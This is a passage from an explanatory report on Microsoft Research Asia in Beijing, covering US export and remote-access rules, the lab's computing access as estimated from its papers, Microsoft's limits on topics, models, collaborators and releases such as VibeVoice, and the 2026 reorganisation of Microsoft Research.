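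The bill could matter more to MSRA than the November rule does. In Congress Docket's summary, remote access means access by a "foreign person" through a network connection, and most of Microsoft's researchers in Beijing are presumably foreign persons in this sense, whoever employs them. The bill alone would not end their remote access, but it would give the department clear authority to write a rule that did, or to exempt the staff of American companies.

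In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a milder rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department does not appear to have issued a final version, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. Because the proposal covered a provider's customers, Washington would have learned more from it about Chinese companies that rent from Azure than about Microsoft's own laboratory.

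### What Microsoft makes available

The best evidence of a difference between the sites is one sentence in the January 2024 *New York Times* article. Two people with knowledge of the Vancouver laboratory told Weise, Metz and McCabe that researchers there could freely use "critical technologies", including computing power and OpenAI's systems. The sentence implies that researchers in Beijing could not use them as freely, but leaves unclear how large the gap was and whether Beijing was short of chips in the building, time on machines abroad, or both.

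US chip controls explain only a shortage of chips on site at the Beijing lab. In January 2024 Microsoft could lawfully have given a team in Beijing as much remote time on A100s as a team in Vancouver, so if Beijing got less, that was the company's choice.

Neither Microsoft nor the two sources gave a reason in the article, so any explanation is a guess, but several are plausible. US officials were already asking about the laboratory, and if Microsoft expected a ban on remote access, it might not have wanted to build a research programme that depended on that access. It may also have worried that people would learn to run its largest systems and then join a Chinese competitor. A more ordinary explanation is that AI chips were scarce everywhere in 2023 and product teams came first, but this would have affected Vancouver too.

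The account is also almost three years old. Microsoft has since bought far more chips, and the political pressure has continued, so the gap could have narrowed or widened.

### What the laboratory's papers show

Researchers often state the hardware they used, which gives a rough check on their access to computing power. In January 2023 Chengyi Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E, a program that imitates a voice from a three-second recording, on 16 Nvidia V100 chips, which Microsoft could have sent to Beijing without a licence. Later that year Yutao Sun and colleagues used 512 chips from AMD's MI200 family for *Retentive Network*, which proposed an alternative to the transformer, the standard design for language models.

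The amount of computing used to train a model depends on how long the chips ran as well as how many there were. The largest model in *Retentive Network* had 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text). By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, or about 4 × 10²¹ operations in this case. If the five hundred chips were MI250Xs running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would have finished in about 14 hours, using some 7,300 chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour).

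For *rStar2-Agent* (2025), Ning Shang and colleagues used 64 MI300Xs for about a week:

64 chips × 7 days × 24 hours = 10,752 chip-hours

DeepSeek reported using about 2.79 million chip-hours to train its V3 model, some 260 times as many as the MSRA run, but the two were different kinds of work. DeepSeek built a 671-billion-parameter model from scratch, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Shang and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained, which was the expensive part. They improved its mathematics through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed.

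DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning is a fairer comparison. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800s for about 198 hours to turn V3 into R1-Zero, its first reasoning model. That is roughly 101,000 chip-hours, only about nine times the MSRA figure, for a far larger model. The *rStar2-Agent* model scored slightly higher than R1, R1-Zero's successor, on a well-known American mathematics contest, so ten thousand chip-hours was evidently enough for a strong result there.

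These numbers are not enough to conclude that MSRA is short of computing power. Shang and colleagues describe their 64 chips as "limited GPU resources", but they present training on so few as an achievement, and a team with more chips could have had the same aim. Researchers who compare designs often prefer many modest runs to one large one, because they can change a single feature at a time. Some of the laboratory's runs are also larger. In 2025 Shuming Ma and colleagues trained *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, a model of about 2 billion parameters, on 4 trillion tokens. The same rule of thumb gives 4.8 × 10²² operations, 12 times the estimate for *Retentive Network*.

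The papers offer more evidence of where the chips were, though they seldom give the location directly. The MI300X has needed a licence for export to China since it went on sale, and BIS presumed denial until January 2026. *rStar2-Agent* appeared in August 2025, so its 64 chips were almost certainly outside China. The MI200s probably were too, but this is less certain because AMD began selling them about a year before the 2022 rule, and some could have reached Beijing before then. At least one MSRA team therefore had access to controlled chips for a week, presumably through Microsoft's own data centres. It is less clear whether anyone used them from Beijing, since a co-author in Vancouver or a colleague in the United States could have run the training.

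Published papers also leave out projects that a shortage would have prevented. A researcher who cannot get 5,000 chips will probably choose another topic, so the lab could publish many successful small experiments despite a serious shortage. To measure a shortage, outsiders would need to know how much computing time Microsoft allots to each site and how many requests it turns down, and the company publishes neither.

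## What researchers may study, use and publish

Microsoft Research Asia's "About us" page describes its researchers as "free to explore and pursue their interests". Microsoft has confirmed several exceptions that this statement omits. A researcher might be free to choose a topic but unable to use the best model for it, work with the best partner or release the finished project.

### Choice of topic

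In January 2024 Microsoft told the *New York Times* that it had set up guardrails to keep the laboratory's researchers away from politically sensitive work. According to *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China*, the company confirmed restrictions on work related to quantum computing, facial recognition and synthetic media (computer-generated speech, images or video). People with knowledge of the matter said Microsoft had limited projects in China "in recent years", the only public indication of when the topic limits began.

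Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had described a narrower limit a few months earlier, in written answers to senators after a hearing on 12 September 2023. Smith (2023) wrote that MSRA did not undertake "any such collaborations in China", meaning joint work with outside academics, on sensitive uses of AI like facial recognition or synthetic media. This wording would allow an MSRA team to study synthetic speech on its own but not with a Chinese university. Smith did not mention quantum computing, but this means little because the senators had asked about AI.

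The laboratory's output fits Smith's version better. In April 2024, three months after the *Times* article, Sicheng Xu and colleagues at MSRA presented VASA-1, which turns one photograph and a sound recording into a video of the person talking. The laboratory also produced the VALL-E voice programs and, in 2025, the speech generator VibeVoice. All of these generate synthetic media, so the restriction cannot be a ban on the subject. It may limit partners or require approval.

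The other two topics, quantum computing and facial recognition, are harder to check. Neither is among the six research directions in Microsoft Research's *MSRA Honorary Scholars* (2026), an internship programme that opened in April. The six are general AI, AI infrastructure, "agentic media", spatial intelligence, AI and the brain, and societal AI. Interns might work on robots, brain signals or the safety of AI agents. Any list of six directions would leave out most of computer science, so the absence of these two topics is only weak evidence of a ban.

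Microsoft has justified the limits in general terms. Smith argued that American leadership in technology is the best protection for US national security, and that work in China helps by giving Microsoft access to talented people. By this reasoning, the controls make it safe to keep the laboratory. Smith did not explain why Microsoft chose these topics.

Quantum computing has the clearest link to US policy on China. President Biden's August 2023 order on American investment in China covered quantum technology as well as AI and semiconductors. Two people told the *Times* that officials had asked Microsoft about the laboratory while drafting the investment rules. The other two topics worry Microsoft outside China too. In 2022 it began requiring customers worldwide to apply for access to its facial recognition service, as it already did for its custom synthetic voices. The use of facial recognition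 against Uyghurs is a further reason for caution in China.

### Models and tools

The best-known limit on tools concerns GPT-4, the language model that Microsoft's partner OpenAI released in March 2023. People with knowledge of the matter told the *Times* that Microsoft had kept researchers in China off the small teams with early access to it. This was probably in autumn 2022. The article, published in January 2024, says "last fall", but GPT-4 had been public for months by autumn 2023.

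Getting access to a model a few months after other researchers can put a researcher at a serious disadvantage. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research used their early access to GPT-4 to write *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which appeared eight days after the model's release and became one of the most widely discussed papers on it. A team in Beijing that first saw GPT-4 on release day could not have competed.

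But MSRA researchers could use OpenAI's released models. In *HuggingGPT*, also from March 2023, Yongliang Shen and colleagues at Zhejiang University and MSRA had ChatGPT split a request into steps and hand each one to a specialised model. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, from November 2025, is better evidence because it is more recent and needed heavier use of an OpenAI model. Tianzhu Ye and colleagues trained a small Alibaba model to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat until it did about as well on a test of conversation. "Black-box" means that the small model learns only from GPT-5-Chat's written answers, without access to its weights or the probabilities it gives to each word. The team must have had many of these answers, though a co-author outside China could have collected them.

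Researchers in Beijing probably could have collected them too. OpenAI blocked direct access from China in July 2024, but Microsoft said that eligible Azure customers there could still use OpenAI's models, which ran in data centres outside China. It seems unlikely that Microsoft would deny its own researchers a service it sold to corporate customers in China. It is less clear what the researchers could use before release, or whether they could examine a model's internals.

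The *Times* account of free access to OpenAI's systems covers only Vancouver, and there is no comparable account for Tokyo, Singapore or Hong Kong. An advertisement for the internship programme, which places students in Beijing and Shanghai, promises priority access to computing power, data and "key tools", and full use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Copilot can run on OpenAI models, among others. The advertisement does not name the models an intern would get, but a laboratory without modern AI tools could hardly make such an offer.

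Some data limits apply to staff in every country except the United States, not just those in China. Smith told the senators that Microsoft gave no engineer outside the United States standing access to Bing chatbot conversations linked to people's names. Those engineers could get conversations without the account details when a task required it. If the rule covers researchers, it applies to those in Vancouver as well as those in China.

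### Collaborators and interns

Microsoft has been most specific about whom MSRA may work with. According to Smith, the laboratory does no joint research with people who study or work at Chinese military institutes and does not give them internships, fellowships or grants. It also does not partner with academics at universities in China that are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List or Unverified List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to organisations on the Entity List. The Unverified List names organisations whose use of American goods the department has been unable to check.

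Smith pointed out that these rules go further than the law. The Entity List restricts exports, and it generally does not stop an American company's researchers from writing an openly published paper with a professor at a listed university.

The rule on listed universities was probably not in force in 2018, because MSRA researchers wrote their disputed papers that year with the National University of Defense Technology, which was already on the Entity List. Microsoft seems to have adopted the rule, or started to enforce it, between then and the autumn of 2023. The 2019 reporting on those papers may have prompted this, but Microsoft has not said so.

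It is unclear whether Microsoft's rules exclude students at listed universities. Harbin Institute of Technology, a major source of researchers in language processing, belongs to a civilian ministry but does a lot of defence work, and the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020. Smith's answer rules out partnerships with Harbin's professors, but it rules out students only if Microsoft counts Harbin as a military institute. The *Times* described a broader rule, under which Microsoft blocks hiring or working with students and researchers from universities "affiliated with China's military". That rule would very likely cover Harbin. The difference matters because internships are one of MSRA's main ways of finding staff. The Honorary Scholars programme gives successful applicants a fast track to interviews for full-time research jobs.

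That programme is open to students anywhere who graduate in 2027 or later, and its announcement does not exclude any university. Microsoft may still apply the rules, since an employer need not print its screening criteria in an advertisement. MSRA still has ties to Chinese academia. In March 2026 Microsoft Research reported that the laboratory had helped to organise the China Computer Federation's awards ceremony in Beijing.

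The limits on collaborators are the most clearly about China. They apply to named Chinese institutions, so a researcher who moved from Beijing to Vancouver might still be unable to work with a former supervisor at Harbin.

### Publication and release

Smith told the Senate that MSRA's research "is made public and freely available globally". Most of the visible record supports this. In 2025 the laboratory released the weights of *BitNet b1.58 2B4T*, so anyone could download and run the model. That December, Microsoft Research presented Agent Lightning, a way to improve AI agents through reinforcement learning with almost no changes to their code. The general AI group in Beijing lists about ten lines of work from 2025 and 2026 in its internship notice, including new ways to train language models. There is no sign of a general block on papers from Beijing, though a list of published work would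 not include anything Microsoft stopped.

The exceptions are mostly programs that imitate people. In June 2024 Sanyuan Chen and colleagues reported that VALL-E 2 matched human speech on two standard tests. They published the method and samples but said they had no plans to put the system in a product or widen public access. They warned that someone could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. The VASA-1 team likewise decided against releasing a demonstration or a product until it was sure people would use the technology responsibly.

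VibeVoice can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft made its code and weights public in late August 2025, then disabled the code repository on 5 September because people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". By then others had copies, which the open licence allowed them to share. In December the team released a smaller real-time version with preset voices, which it said were partly meant to protect against deepfakes. A speech recognition model followed in January 2026. The Beijing group still listed VibeVoice among its open-source research in Microsoft Research's April notice.

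Fear of fraud is enough to explain why Microsoft held back the voice programs VALL-E 2 and VibeVoice. Synthetic media is on the list of topics restricted under the China guardrails, but the evidence suggests that the guardrails were not the reason. If Microsoft had acted because of where the researchers worked, it should also have hesitated over BitNet, which came from the same group. Companies without a laboratory in Beijing made similar choices. Meta withheld its speech generator Voicebox in 2023 because of the risk of misuse, and OpenAI limited its voice-copying program to a few partners in 2024. Politics may have added to Microsoft's caution, because a scandal over a deepfake tool made in Beijing would be especially awkward for the company in Washington, but nothing in its explanations suggests this.

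### Changes across Microsoft Research

Researchers at Microsoft's American laboratories have also lost some control over their work. In 2023 the machine-learning researcher John Langford and several colleagues set up AI Frontiers, a group of about 50 people within Microsoft Research. In early September 2026 Microsoft moved the group into Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own models and consumer AI products. Langford left and explained why in *The End of AI Frontiers* (2026).

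Langford objected to the priorities of Microsoft AI's leaders, many of whom came from the startup Inflection. They believed in making models larger and in "aggressively not research". Langford accepted that larger models predict better and that the returns are easier to forecast, but thought that new designs could produce the same ability for half the cost. He did not go back to Microsoft Research because he saw no way to get his work into products from there, and because the company had "non-consensually reorged away" a group that was doing well.

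This is Langford's side of the story, and he had just lost the argument. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) also cites a Microsoft page saying that AI Frontiers would continue its research on agents and models in the new division. But Langford wrote that every other founding leader of the group had reached a similar conclusion to his.

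Parts of Langford's account are relevant to Beijing, although he does not mention MSRA. He calls the supply of computing power an "often-severe bottleneck" for AI Frontiers, so a researcher at MSRA who cannot get enough chips may have the same problem as colleagues in New York. Langford set up the group because he thought a lone researcher with a clever idea could no longer keep up with large, well-supported teams. If he is right, the freedom to follow one's own interests is worth less than it was in 2015, wherever the researcher works. MSRA may have concentrated its internships on six directions for that reason rather than because of any rule about China.

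Microsoft Research also changed leaders in March 2026, when Igor Tsyganskiy took over from Peter Lee, according to GeekWire. Tsyganskiy remained Microsoft's chief information security officer. He has not announced any change to the Beijing laboratory's rules, though his security role might lead him to take a stricter view of it. Lee became president of Microsoft Science and is now leaving that post. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reports that Lee will advise the racing team on AI and places the move among a wave of executive departures. Nothing indicates that the move is related to China.

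MSRA does not seem to have followed AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI. In September 2026 its "About us" page still described it as part of Microsoft Research's global network. Its stated programme had not obviously changed either. *Inside Microsoft Research Asia*, a presentation by Cheng, Guo and other senior staff at the laboratory, emphasises fundamental research and long-term breakthroughs, along with uses in healthcare and finance.

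The exact chain of command is less clear. Microsoft Research's *Doug Burger* describes Burger as managing director of its "worldwide core research labs", with more than 700 researchers and engineers, but does not list the laboratories. The total doesn't show whether MSRA is one of them, because some copies of the *Times* article give MSRA's size as 800 people and a repost gives it as 200.

Microsoft AI has a new link to the laboratory through the Asia-Pacific R&D Group. Qi Zhang, the group's chairman since September, became president of Microsoft AI in the region in 2024 and is responsible for the group's technology and product strategy, according to Caijing. The link could bring pressure for research that products can use sooner, but it could also give MSRA's researchers the route into products that Langford could not find.
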